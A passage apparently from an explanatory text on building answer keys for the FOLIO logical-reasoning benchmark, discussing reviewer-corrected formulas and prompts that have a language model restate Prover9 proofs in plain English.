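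Their corrected formulas are the safest basis for an answer key, because each reviewer checked the other's half of the data and the release explains every correction. A theorem prover can also supply full proofs. The prompts in *Diverse Reasoning Paths Matter* (2026) give a language model proofs of FOLIO problems from the prover Prover9 to rewrite in plain English. Prover9 assumes that the conclusion is false and derives a contradiction, so its steps needn't resemble those of a person or a language model. The prompts also instruct the model to vary its explanations, with some working backwards from the conclusion and others building up from the premises. Such proofs can show which premises are enough for an answer, but not the order in which a model uses them.
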